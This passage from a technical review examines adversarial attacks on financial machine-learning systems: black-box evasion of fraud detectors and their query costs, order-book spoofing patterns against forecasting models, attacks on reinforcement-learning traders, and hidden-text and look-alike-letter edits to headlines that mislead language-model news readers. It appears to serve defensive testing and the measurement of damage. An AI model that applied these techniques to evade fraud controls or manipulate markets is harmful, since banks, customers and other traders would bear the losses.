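| HopSkipJump | 196 seconds | 2.3 days | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 422 seconds | 4.9 days | 9.4% |

A2PM used the fewest resources and was also the most successful attack. It succeeded partly because it followed the table's rules throughout, whereas the researchers repaired the other attacks' records only at the end. ZOO was fast but useless here, probably because its trial changes were too small to cross a split. However, A2PM needs a representative sample of the data, which an outsider may not have. A fraud model with hundreds of columns would probably also take longer to attack than this four-field model.

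### What queries cost an attacker

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, measured how many queries an attacker needs to fool a boosted-tree model when they can see only its decisions. On HIGGS, a physics dataset, their attack used 4,229 queries per record to reach an average L2 distance of 0.346. Roughly halving that distance, to 0.170, took 29,598 queries, about seven times as many.

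Even the lower count is far above the 560 attempts available against the invented card issuer. If the feature selector of Pandey and colleagues reduced the number of attempts by the reported 75% here too, the attack would still need about 1,060.

Total queries are an incomplete measure because a refusal usually costs more than an acceptance. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, separate the two:

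cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

A flagged query is one the model classifies as bad, such as a declined payment. The researchers counted both kinds in attacks on a network that classifies photographs. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a set distance from the original photograph. OPT is the attack by Cheng and colleagues.

| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged |
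|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 |

Suppose a card-fraud attack needed as many queries as HopSkipJump does under the L2 norm, and each declined payment cost the fraudster a $20 card. Refining one payment would mean 953 declined payments, at a cost of about $19,000. A tester running the same search on a private copy of the model would pay only for a little electricity.

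An attacker can get fewer refusals by making more attempts that are accepted. Suppose a fraudster wants to find the largest payment a detector will accept, somewhere below $1,024. Repeatedly halving the range takes about 10 attempts, roughly half of them refused. Starting at $1 and going up a dollar at a time takes about 500 attempts on average, but only one is refused. Debenedetti and colleagues built this idea into existing attacks and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For HopSkipJump, however, flagged queries fell by a factor of at most 1.8, while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400.

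*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises these stealthy attacks for ignoring the cost of unflagged queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred flagged ones. The attacks may also fail to stay hidden, since even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, according to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024).

Card fraud also differs from the image filters these researchers had in mind, because an accepted query can be a successful theft. In the HopSkipJump example, the detector would accept 799 trial payments, so the fraudster would have little need for the final, optimised one.

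Rate limits slow attacks down. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, an attack that needs 1,752 queries per record would take about a minute for one record and nearly two years for a million.

### The survey's comparison and risk ranking

*When AI Meets Wall Street*, the survey by Zeng and colleagues, compares the attack families in O notation, which describes how the work grows with the size of the input. For a record with N values, the survey lists O(N) for a single step, O(kN) for k steps, and, for universal perturbations, a constant amount of work for each additional record. On one model, ten steps do take about ten times as long as one, but the notation is much less useful for comparing attacks on different models.

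The arithmetic needed to compute one gradient grows roughly with the number of weights in the model. Among the order-book models of Goldblum and colleagues, the linear model has 18,000 weights (6,000 inputs times three classes), while the largest network has four hidden layers of 8,000 units and about 240 million weights. One attack step on the network therefore takes about 13,000 times as much arithmetic as one step on the linear model. Even a 200-step attack on the linear model takes far less arithmetic than one step on the network.

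Surrogate training is also missing. Goldblum and colleagues trained the network on 3,000 batches of 3,000 samples, which is 9 million gradients, or 180 times as many as the universal perturbation needed. A transfer attacker has to find data and do similar training before computing the first perturbation.

The constant marginal compute of a universal perturbation is also hard to compare with the other entries, because adding a fixed pattern to N values takes N additions, which is O(N) as well. The attacker saves computation by not having to run the model.

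The survey ranks universal and cross-model transfer attacks as the highest systemic risk, because they undermine the assumption that secret or varied models protect a firm. That is a good reason to test for transfer, but it doesn't establish the ranking. The survey's financial evidence comes mainly from an experiment on simulated Bitcoin trading and the fraud study by Fok and colleagues (cited as "Foka"). It also mentions transfer in the order-book work, which it credits to "Battista". These experiments tested a few models in simulations or on past data. They didn't measure systemic risk, because none tested one perturbation against several firms or tracked losses spreading from one firm to others.

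The survey grades systemic risk in its table of poisoning attacks but not in its table of evasion attacks, so the ranking is best treated as a hypothesis. It is plausible because a universal perturbation is so easy to reuse, but a better reason for a tester to run transfer attacks early is that an outsider has the means to carry them out.

### An order of tests

Running a fast attack first, then a slow one only on the records the first fails to break, usually saves time. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports that CAPGD, the gradient attack, ran 75 times faster than MOEVA, the evolutionary search. At that ratio, running CAPGD first saves time if it breaks more than one record in 75. The combined attack was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. The saving is smaller on a model such as STG, where CAPGD broke only about one bad loan in six and MOEVA had to run on the rest.

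A team of one or two people with a private copy of the model could proceed as follows:

1. Try random feasible changes on about 1,000 bad cases that the model catches. This costs almost nothing, exposes mistakes in the constraint list and provides a control for the later attacks.
2. Attack the private copy directly. For a neural network, run a single step and then ten steps with five restarts. For boosted trees, use a score-based search with the rules built in. Scores from the copy are nearly free, so this is the cheapest way to estimate the worst case.
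3. Train one simple surrogate and one neural network on data that an outsider could obtain, then submit their adversarial examples to the target. This comes before the decision-based attack because a real attacker would need only one live attempt per record.
4. Run a decision-based attack on a few dozen records, with the attacker's real limit on attempts. If the limit is two attempts per card and the fraudster has few cards, skip this step.

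A large team should start with the same first three steps, because it is cheaper to find a coding error on 1,000 records than on a million. It can then go further:

1. Run an evolutionary search on every surviving record. For tree models, add an exact solver on a sample, since only the solver can show that no smaller change works.
2. Train more surrogates, varying both the type of model and the amount of data shared with the target. One failed surrogate says little about the next.
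3. Build a universal perturbation if the target is a trading model, or if many customers face the same model. Include the cost of training the surrogate.
4. Simulate a live campaign with blocked cards, delayed answers and regular retraining. This comes last because it takes the most engineering, and the earlier results show which attacks are worth simulating.

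## Measuring the damage to trading models

A wrong forecast affects a trading firm's finances only if it changes a trade, and the changed trade can lose money, make money or break even. A test of the damage therefore has to trace the attack from the order or headline the attacker controls, through the forecast and the trade, to the firm's profit or loss. Much of the published evidence covers only the effect on the forecast.

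### From orders to model inputs

A limit order offers to buy shares at or below a stated price, or to sell them at or above one. It stays in the order book until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. Goldblum and colleagues reduced each snapshot of the book to a size-weighted average price:

average = (sum of price × shares) / (sum of shares)

The sums cover the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices. A hypothetical order book with two prices on each side shows how an attacker can move the average.

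| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $9.02 | 6,000 |
| Sell | $9.01 | 4,000 |
| Buy | $9.00 | 3,000 |
| Buy | $8.99 | 5,000 |

The average is $9.0061. A new order to sell 2,000 shares at $9.02 raises it to $9.0075, while the same order at $9.01 raises it only to $9.0065. The more distant order moves the average over three times as far and is less likely to execute. This may be why the attacks in the experiment placed most of their orders at the edges of the book. Extra sell orders usually raise the average, even though a human trader would tend to read them as a sign that the price is about to fall.

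The simulated attacker could add whole shares at any of the twenty prices but could not change the prices, so the average had to stay between the lowest and highest price in the snapshot.

An order placed early in the minute also affects later snapshots. The simulation kept each order in the book until any trade took place at its price, then treated it as filled. It also had to track each order as the market moved, because a sell order at $9.02 goes from second-best price to best when the shares at $9.01 sell out. The researchers wrote these rules in a form that let them compute gradients through the whole simulation.

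The experiments capped the capital the attack required, meaning the total value of the attacker's orders if all of them executed. The actual cost, measured as the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, averaged less than $1 before fees. Few orders executed in so short a time, and prices rose about as often as they fell.

### Ford, General Electric and Nvidia

The data came from the first hour of trading on the Nasdaq exchange in September and October 2019. For each share, the researchers used 16 days for training and four for testing. They trained a linear model, a multilayer perceptron (a neural network with fully connected layers) and an LSTM to make the ten-second forecast of up, down or no significant change.

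The white-box attack raised the model's loss in up to 200 gradient steps of random length. It stopped as soon as the forecast was wrong or the orders required more than $100,000. The attack then rounded any order for at least 0.05 of a share up to a whole share. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the average capital and fraction of the book that successful attacks needed.

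| Share and model | Accuracy | Random orders | Attack | Capital | Share of book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.66% | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford, perceptron | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric, linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| General Electric, perceptron | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 | 0.4% |
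| General Electric, LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia, perceptron | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

The attack cut the Ford perceptron's accuracy to 7.22%, making four-fifths of its correct forecasts wrong. Random orders worth more than $2 million, over 80 times the capital used in the attack, lowered accuracy by only 3.44 points, so the choice of orders caused most of the damage. The perceptrons forecast better than the linear models but were more fragile on all three shares. The LSTMs appear more robust than the perceptrons, but the researchers suspected that this was due to gradient masking.

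Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 each at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded at about a fifth of Ford's volume. A budget of $100,000 buys about 11,100 Ford shares but only 555 Nvidia shares. A gradient attack tends to spread tiny changes over many of the 120,000 size entries in a minute of data, and rounding each up to a whole Nvidia share soon uses up the budget. The successful attacks took up about 2.5% of the book, so they would also have been easier to notice.

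Goldblum and colleagues infer that forecasts for expensive, thinly traded shares are more robust, at least for models that use this average. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that gradient steps followed by rounding work badly on such shares. A search that tried whole-share orders directly might find effective attacks that this method misses.

### One pattern of orders for unseen data

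The white-box attack requires the victim's parameters, the correct answer and data from the end of the minute, none of which a live attacker would have. The researchers therefore also built targeted universal perturbations. These are patterns of orders, each with a set time, size and distance from the best price, so an attacker can prepare them in advance.

The table gives results for Ford. The denominator is the number of inputs that the target model classified correctly before the attack and that did not already belong to the class the attacker wanted.

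| Target | Pattern built on the linear model | Pattern built on the perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Perceptron | 23.75% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The patterns increased the size of the order book by between 0.8% and 1.1%. The most successful pattern, which was built on the perceptron and used against the LSTM, increased it by 0.8%. The LSTM had been the most resistant to direct attacks, but it was the easiest model to fool with a pattern built on another model.

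The attacker could keep the pattern small with only a modest loss of effectiveness. In one comparison, a pattern built without a size penalty fooled the model on 157 of 341 eligible inputs and added 3.8% to the book. With the penalty, the pattern fooled the model on 123 inputs and added 0.9%.

To make a model predict a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. The paper suggests that this works either because the orders imitate downward momentum or because they create a peak or trough from which the model predicts a return to the normal price. The second explanation fits the formula better, since the final sell orders raise the average, which can then fall.

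The attacker in *Taking Over the Stock Market* instead adds a universal perturbation directly to the data stream. The attacker needs no trading capital but has to break into the feed.

### How much the accuracy figures prove

The order-book models barely beat chance (33.3%). Goldblum and colleagues put the standard error of each accuracy at about 0.5 points, based on 10,000 test samples. But all those samples came from four hours of trading, which contain only 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes. With that many independent tests, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. The Ford perceptron's lead of 3.2 points over chance would then be fairly convincing, but the linear model's lead of 1.3 points could easily be luck. Random orders raised the accuracy of the linear Nvidia model to 37.47%, higher than any model in the experiment achieved on clean data, which suggests differences of this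 size mean little.

The fall of 29 points also depends on knowing the future, because the attack acts only on forecasts that would have been right, and a real attacker can't tell which those are. If a universal pattern made the Ford perceptron predict "down" every time, the attacker would have complete control of the forecast, but accuracy would drop only from 36.56% to about 33%, because the price does fall about a third of the time. For a targeted attack, the tester should report how often the forecast moves to the attacker's choice, across all inputs, and what the victim then trades.

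Timing is another difficulty. The experiment starts the pattern at the beginning of the one-minute window that the model reads. A live model might forecast every second, each time from a window that starts a second later, and the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern works when it starts at a different point in the window.

Other traders also do not react in the simulation, which replays their historical orders exactly, whatever the attacker does. In a live market, some of them would read the same misleading order book and trade on it, which could strengthen the attack or fill the attacker's orders. In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) carried out adversarial examples as trades in a simulated order book and found that they could harm certain participants. This is closer to real trading, but the market was a toy model.

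### Spoofing and the law

Goldblum and colleagues note that their program rediscovered a known form of manipulation from historical data. Like a spoofer, it placed orders at the edges of the book, but it computed those orders from a model instead of relying on a trader's experience.

Spoofing is illegal even when it is automated. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added an explicit ban to the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and swaps. The ban defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. For shares such as Ford, US authorities can use the older prohibitions on manipulation and fraud in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price.

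Intent to manipulate is usually the hardest part to prove, because honest traders also cancel many orders. If investigators obtained an attack program's code, intent could be easier to prove, because they could see what the orders were meant to achieve. But Goldblum and colleagues point out that optimised orders may be harder to spot from the outside than hand-made ones. A firm testing its own model should use recorded or simulated data, because placing the same orders on a live exchange could itself be manipulation.

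*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) examines which real orders could mislead the market, using data on individual orders from a cryptocurrency exchange. Its neural network predicts the distribution of price movements from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. The researchers then calculated what a spoofer could expect to gain from each order. Over four days in December 2024, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market, though this does not mean that the traders who placed them were spoofing.

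The same study found that distance from the best price was essential to describing how orders move prices. The size-weighted average fixes the effect of distance, giving the most remote orders the most influence per share. A model that learned a different relationship might be vulnerable to different orders, so a tester should recompute Goldblum's patterns before using them.

### Traders that learn from rewards

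Some trading programs, such as deep Q-networks (DQNs), choose actions directly instead of forecasting a price. A DQN is a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each possible action, and the action with the highest estimate is taken. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) attacked two DQNs by changing their inputs.

The simpler agent traded one Russian share at a time, using minute-by-minute prices from 2015 and 2016. It could buy, wait or sell, and its reward was its percentage profit minus commission. The other agent used TensorTrade, an open-source trading framework, with hourly cryptocurrency data from 2020. It started with $10,000 and 10 bitcoins and chose among 181 actions, which combined buying or selling with different trade sizes and exit rules. Its reward was based on the Sharpe ratio, the average return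 above a risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns.

The attacker had white-box access and could alter only the latest observation. For the simple agent, the researchers started FGSM at ε = 0.0001 and raised ε to as much as 0.001 if the action did not change. When they attacked every step, FGSM changed the agent's action in 66% of 31,779 attempts, and a limited version of the Carlini-Wagner attack changed it in 41%.

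On TensorTrade, an attack counted as successful only if it changed the type of action, for example from buying to selling. FGSM succeeded in six of 242 attempts and Carlini-Wagner in six of 246. The Carlini-Wagner attack still reduced the agent's total reward by up to roughly 140 million, about all the reward it would otherwise have received, but the agent's net worth stayed within $100 of the unattacked agent's.

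The gap also appeared when the attacker aimed for a particular action.

| Targeted attack on TensorTrade | Largest fall in reward, approximate | Largest fall in net worth, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20 million | $2,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 140 million | $1,400 |

The attack that reduced the reward less caused the larger financial loss. At early 2020 prices of about $7,000 to $10,000 per bitcoin, the starting portfolio was worth between $80,000 and $110,000, so a loss of $2,000 was around 2% of its value.

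The way TensorTrade calculates the reward probably explains much of the gap. Sharpe ratios are normally single-digit numbers, so a total in the millions suggests that the program was dividing by a number close to zero. It adds a small constant to the standard deviation of returns to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant were one billionth, an average return of 0.01% with no variation would score about 100,000. A single trade that made returns vary could wipe out that score while losing almost no money. A firm that monitored only the reward could therefore raise a false alarm over a harmless attack, or miss one that slowly emptied the account.

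Some of the altered observations were also impossible. The relative strength index, a common trading indicator, runs from 0 to 100, but one attack raised it from 100 to 100.93. The attack changed the agent's three inputs separately, even though they all come from the same prices. In another example, the latest price fell further than before while the index went up. An attacker who manipulated the price feed could not produce that combination, so the experiment is a better measure of the agent's sensitivity than of a realistic threat.

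Faghan and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack that delays the latest observation by one step, so the agent acts on old data. They consider it a serious concern because it takes little computation and the old data look normal.

A later version of the paper, by Piazza, Faghan and colleagues, adds an attack that uses a copy trained to imitate the target. Behzadan and Hsu (2019) had already described the underlying method in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*. It is a transfer attack in which a surrogate learns to imitate the target's actions from records of what the target observed and did.

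According to a survey by Zeng and colleagues, attacks on the copies also worked against the target and significantly lowered its performance, even when the recorded examples were imperfect or incomplete. However, the survey misdescribes some other trading studies. Recording the examples may be the hardest part, because exchanges do not publicly disclose which program placed each order.

An attacker can harm a trading agent without tampering with its data. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) describes an attacker that reduces the agent's reward and profit just by trading in the same simulated market. This is closer to what a rival trader could do than tampering with the agent's data.

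### Altered headlines

Trading programs that read news give attackers another input to change. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an early attack that misled stock predictors by quoting an influential person's post with a word or two altered. Newer trading systems use language models to read the news, and *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measures how attacks on one such system affected its returns.

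The system traded shares in ten large US companies. An LSTM predicted each share's next daily price, and FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, scored the headlines from −1 to 1. The program averaged the scores over seven days, combined them with the price forecast and traded at the next market open. It started with $1 million in a simulation covering February 2024 to April 2025, which included transaction costs of $0.005 per share and an allowance for getting worse prices than expected. It returned 19.22%, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

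The attacker knew one of the ten companies and could alter headlines about it on one day. The researchers tested two edits that a human reader would not see:

- Replacing letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so that the program could not tell which share the headline was about.
- Adding the hidden words "losses and layoffs" to the web code of the headline, so that the program read good news as bad.

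A separate 14-month simulation was run for each combination of company, day and edit, and its final return was compared with that of the unattacked system.

| Edit | Headlines misread | Average change in return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic letters | 99.1% given no company or the wrong one | −3.67 points | −17.70 points |
| Hidden words | 65.6% changed between positive and negative | −3.18 points | −17.70 points |

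The Cyrillic letters caused an average loss of $36,700 on $1 million. The system usually still made a profit, so its owners would have had no obvious reason to suspect an attack. These figures are changes in total return over 14 months, although the paper's abstract calls them changes in annual return.

Both edits produced the same worst-case loss, which came from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. Altering Nvidia headlines with Cyrillic letters one day later raised the final return by 4.58 points, the best result for the system. Both dates fall near the start of the simulation, when one different trade could affect more than a year of later trades. The largest losses therefore seem to depend more on which trade changed and what the market did next than on the wording of the attack.

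The average is better evidence that the edits do harm. For the Cyrillic letters, the average absolute change was 4.46 points, and losses outweighed gains by about ten to one. But this edit mainly hides a headline from the system, and deleting the headline might do just as much damage. Without a deletion test for comparison, the experiment shows the harm from losing the news for a day, but not whether Cyrillic letters are worse than a broken news feed.

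Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other language models. The average effect of the Cyrillic letters, ignoring its direction, was 0.5 points with OpenAI's o3, 2.0 with GPT-5 and about 4 with two models built for finance. None of these models is still the latest from its maker. For all nine models, the share of days on which the attack affected trading equals, to one decimal place, the percentage-point fall in the share of headlines matched to the right company. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so the trading results for these models may not be independent of the headline results.

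It is uncertain how easily an attacker could alter a headline. The researchers consider tampering inside a major news vendor unlikely, but a dishonest author or an intruder between the publisher and the trading firm could change the text. Three of the four web-scraping tools the researchers checked kept hidden text, and none corrected look-alike letters by default. The researchers also contacted 83 people directly for a survey, and 27 finance professionals answered. In this small sample, 24 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade.

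Later studies used completely invented stories, which are harder to filter out because nothing is wrong with the text itself. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time on average against a language-model trader, over 10,000 decisions on 15 shares. All the trading was simulated. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) summarises AutoRedTrader, an attack that refined its fake news according to the agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. Counting every item that reached the decision would therefore give more than twice the true number of changed trades.

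### From a wrong forecast to a loss

Two identical forecasting errors can cost a firm very different amounts. Suppose a share's best buying price is $9.00 and its best selling price is $9.01. Ten seconds later, they are $9.02 and $9.03. The firm trades 1,000 shares and pays a fee of $0.005 per share each time it buys or sells.

| Forecast | Trades | Result before fees | Result after fees | Damage from the attack |
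|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up (no attack) | Buy at $9.01, sell at $9.02 | +$10 | $0 | – |
| No change | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Down | Sell borrowed shares at $9.00, buy them back at $9.03 | −$30 | −$40 | $40 |

Both attacked forecasts are wrong, but trading on one loses money while trading on the other breaks even. Trading on the correct forecast also breaks even, because the bid-ask spread uses up half of the two-cent rise and fees use up the rest.

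The same arithmetic makes it unclear how much an attack on the Ford perceptron would cost its owner. Suppose the model is right 36.56% of the time, its errors are split evenly between the other two outcomes, and every significant price change is two cents. When it predicts a rise or a fall, its expected gain is 2 × (0.3656 − 0.3172), or about 0.1 cents per share. If the gap between buying and selling prices is one cent, the firm loses about 0.9 cents per share before fees. An attack that made the model predict "no change" would therefore save the firm money. A real firm might trade only on its strongest forecasts or find cheaper ways to trade, but the experiment doesn't test either.

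*From orders to prices* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with data from Xetra, a German trading system. Its model could predict returns over very short periods, but order costs and the effect of the trader's own orders on the price could still reduce profits.

A tester can measure the financial damage in the following steps:

1. Fix the trading rule before running any attack. Write down which forecasts lead to a trade, how many shares the firm buys or sells, how long it holds them and how much time passes between the forecast and the order.
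2. Run the rule on unaltered data that the model has not seen. Use prices at which the firm could really have traded, since nobody can buy at the size-weighted average. If the system loses money without an attack, report that first.
3. Subtract fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and an allowance for worse prices on large orders. Count orders that would not have executed as missed trades.
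4. Run the system again with the attack. Keep the starting cash, market data, costs and random seed the same, and let each changed trade affect the cash and shares available for later ones.
5. Subtract the final value of the attacked account from that of the unattacked one. Rizvani and colleagues multiply the change in return by the starting capital, so a fall of 3.67 points on $1 million is $36,700.
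6. Repeat the attack at many starting times. Report the average, the median, the worst case and the share of attacks that made the firm richer, along with how many forecasts and trades changed.
7. Run random changes of the same size, and for news also try deleting the headline. An arbitrary change can also lower the final return, so a loss alone doesn't show that the attack was well designed.
8. Vary the assumptions that matter most, such as fees, delays and the chance that an order executes. If possible, repeat the test in a simulated market where other traders respond.
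9. Keep a separate account for the attacker, including fees and any orders that execute by accident.

The attacker's profit or loss is often quite different from the victim's. In the example above, the victim loses $40, but that money may go to other traders. If the attacker placed $24,055 of Ford sell orders, the average for the perceptron, and all of them executed at $9 just before the price rose by two cents, the attacker would lose about $53.

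## Measuring the damage to fraud detection and credit scoring

A missed fraud or a bad loan is easier to price than a wrong share forecast, because the bank loses roughly the payment or the part of the loan it can't recover. It is harder to estimate how many extra errors an attack would cause among a firm's real customers, and most published tests report only a success rate or a fall in accuracy.

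### What accuracy hides

A hypothetical card issuer processes one million payments, of which 1,700 (0.17%) are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1,000 genuine payments. An attack then cuts recall, the share of frauds caught, to 60%.

| | Before attack | Under attack | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed frauds | 170 | 680 | 1,700 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 0% |
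| Precision | 60.5% | 50.5% | – |
| Accuracy | 99.88% | 99.83% | 99.83% |

The attack quadruples the number of missed frauds but lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, which leaves the detector about as accurate as flagging no payments at all. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, also falls, although the attack causes no new false alarms.

PR-AUC is more informative than accuracy, but it combines results from every possible threshold, and a bank uses only one. A test should therefore also report recall at the bank's own threshold. Staff can check only so many alerts, so fraud teams often fix the share of genuine payments that the detector may flag. Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, set this share at 1%. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and their data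 included about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. With the share of genuine payments flagged set at 1%, their detector caught 58% of the frauds before any attack.

In every 10,000 such payments, the detector would catch about 70 of 120 frauds and raise 99 false alarms, a precision of 41%. But the researchers kept every card with a fraud and only 5% of the cards without one, so fraud is rarer in the network's real traffic. If only 0.1% of payments were fraudulent, the same detector would catch about six frauds for every 100 false alarms. Recall doesn't depend on the mix of fraud and genuine payments, but precision, accuracy and PR-AUC do. A tester who has kept only a sample of the genuine payments should reweight them to match real traffic before reporting any of those three.

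Recall is also imprecise when it is measured on few frauds. A recall of 60% measured on 100 frauds has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. For the invented issuer, that margin is 170 frauds in either direction.

### From extra errors to money

The extra loss from an attack on a fraud detector is roughly

frauds × share that use the attack × fall in recall × average loss per missed fraud

If every fraudster attacks and each missed fraud costs $120, the issuer loses an extra 1,700 × 1 × 0.30 × $120 = $61,200, or $6,120 if only one fraudster in ten attacks.

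The same method works for lending. Suppose 200 applicants would default if approved, and the lender normally approves 40 of them but approves 100 under attack. If each loan is $10,000 and the lender loses 60% of it in a default, each default costs $6,000, so the 60 extra approvals cost $360,000.

Both examples use invented inputs. The share of criminals who attack is the least certain input because there is almost no public evidence about it.

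A firm can undo some of the damage by making its threshold stricter, but then turns away more good customers. Suppose undoing these attacks meant declining 4,000 more genuine payments, at a cost of $10 each in lost fees and complaints, or refusing 320 more borrowers who would have repaid, at a cost of $900 each in lost profit.

| | Extra loss if all attack | Extra loss if one in ten attack | Cost of a stricter threshold |
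|---|---|---|---|
| Card issuer | $61,200 | $6,120 | $40,000 |
| Lender | $360,000 | $36,000 | $288,000 |

The stricter threshold is worth its cost if everyone attacks, but not if only one in ten does. It would also stop some frauds and defaults that involve no attack, but in these examples even stopping all of them would not cover the cost.

A credit-scoring model can refuse more good applicants than risky ones. Before any attack, the model in Cartella and colleagues' German Credit experiment caught 82 of the 90 risky applicants in the test set. Its precision of 42.5% implies that it also refused about 111 of the 210 good ones.

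The average loss can also change, because fraudsters choose the amounts. For the invented issuer, the extra loss would fall from $61,200 to $20,400 if fraudsters had to halve their payments to get past the detector, and rise to $142,800 if they found they could double them.

Counting payments can also mislead when a theft involves several of them. Carminati and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who steals €10,000 in a day through 24 hourly payments of about €417. If the bank spotted the fifth payment and blocked the account, the detector would have missed 80% of the payments submitted but prevented 83% of the planned theft.

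### Baviskar's expected losses

Baviskar's December 2025 study tried to measure financial damage directly. It ran FGSM and ten-step PGD against a small neural credit model with ε = 0.05. The abstract also mentions fraud data, but the results cover only loan defaults, and the paper merely outlines how to extend the method to fraud.

| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.7350 | 0.6584 | 0.6575 |
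| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 37,376 | 37,912 | 38,141 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 53,814 | 54,029 | 54,192 |

Calibration error is the average gap between predicted risks and actual default rates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Value at risk is the level that 95% of losses do not exceed, and expected shortfall is the average loss beyond that level.

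FGSM did about 99% as much damage as PGD to AUROC and expected loss, but only about half as much to the Brier score and 57% as much to expected shortfall. A tester who cares only about how the model ranks borrowers could therefore use FGSM, while a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted risks needs to test with PGD. Tail losses rose very little under either attack. PGD raised expected shortfall by only 0.7%, compared with 5.1% for expected loss.

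The amounts are in "notional units", and Baviskar doesn't state the loan sizes or the share of each loan lost in a default. If that share is the same for every loan, halving it would halve all the amounts but leave the 5.1% unchanged. The percentage still depends on which borrowers have the largest loans.

A bigger problem is that the expected loss isn't money that a lender lost. It is the sum, over all loans, of

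predicted default risk × share lost in a default × loan size

so an attack that changes the predictions changes the expected loss even if every borrower behaves as before. The attacks were also untargeted. They raised the predicted risk of good borrowers and lowered that of defaulters, and since most borrowers repay, the total went up.

A hypothetical example with ten loan applicants shows how misleading this can be. Each applicant asks for $10,000, and the lender would lose 60% of that in a default. Eight would repay and two would default. The lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 0.35.

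| | Risk given to the eight | Risk given to the two | Expected loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.15 | 0.40 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Untargeted attack on all ten | 0.20 | 0.30 | $13,200 | $12,000 |
| Attack by the two defaulters | 0.15 | 0.30 | $10,800 | $12,000 |

In the realistic case, where only the defaulters attack, the expected loss falls while the actual loss rises from zero to $12,000. The rise of about 5% that Baviskar reports therefore shows that the model's risk estimates moved, but not how much a lender would lose. Baviskar also reports that the model missed more high-risk borrowers under attack. That would be better evidence, but Baviskar gives no number for it.

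The paper's formula for the best threshold seems to be upside down. A lender should refuse an applicant when the likely loss from approving is greater than the likely profit, which means when the risk is above

cost of a wrong refusal / (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a missed default)

With the invented costs of $900 and $6,000, the threshold is 0.13. Baviskar puts the cost of a missed default in the numerator, which gives 0.87, and at that threshold the lender would approve nearly everyone. The error may not have affected the results, because the program finds its thresholds by trying many values and comparing their costs.

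In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) reported that PGD with ε = 0.1 did 1.97 times as much damage to AUROC in periods of market stress as in calm ones. If this result holds, testing on data from calm years would understate the danger in a recession. But Baviskar trained a separate model for each period, so the difference may come from the models rather than the economy. AUROC before the attack was also close to 1.0 in both periods, compared with 0.735 in the first study. Real borrowers are rarely so predictable, so information about the outcome may have leaked into the inputs.

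### A bank's overdraft system

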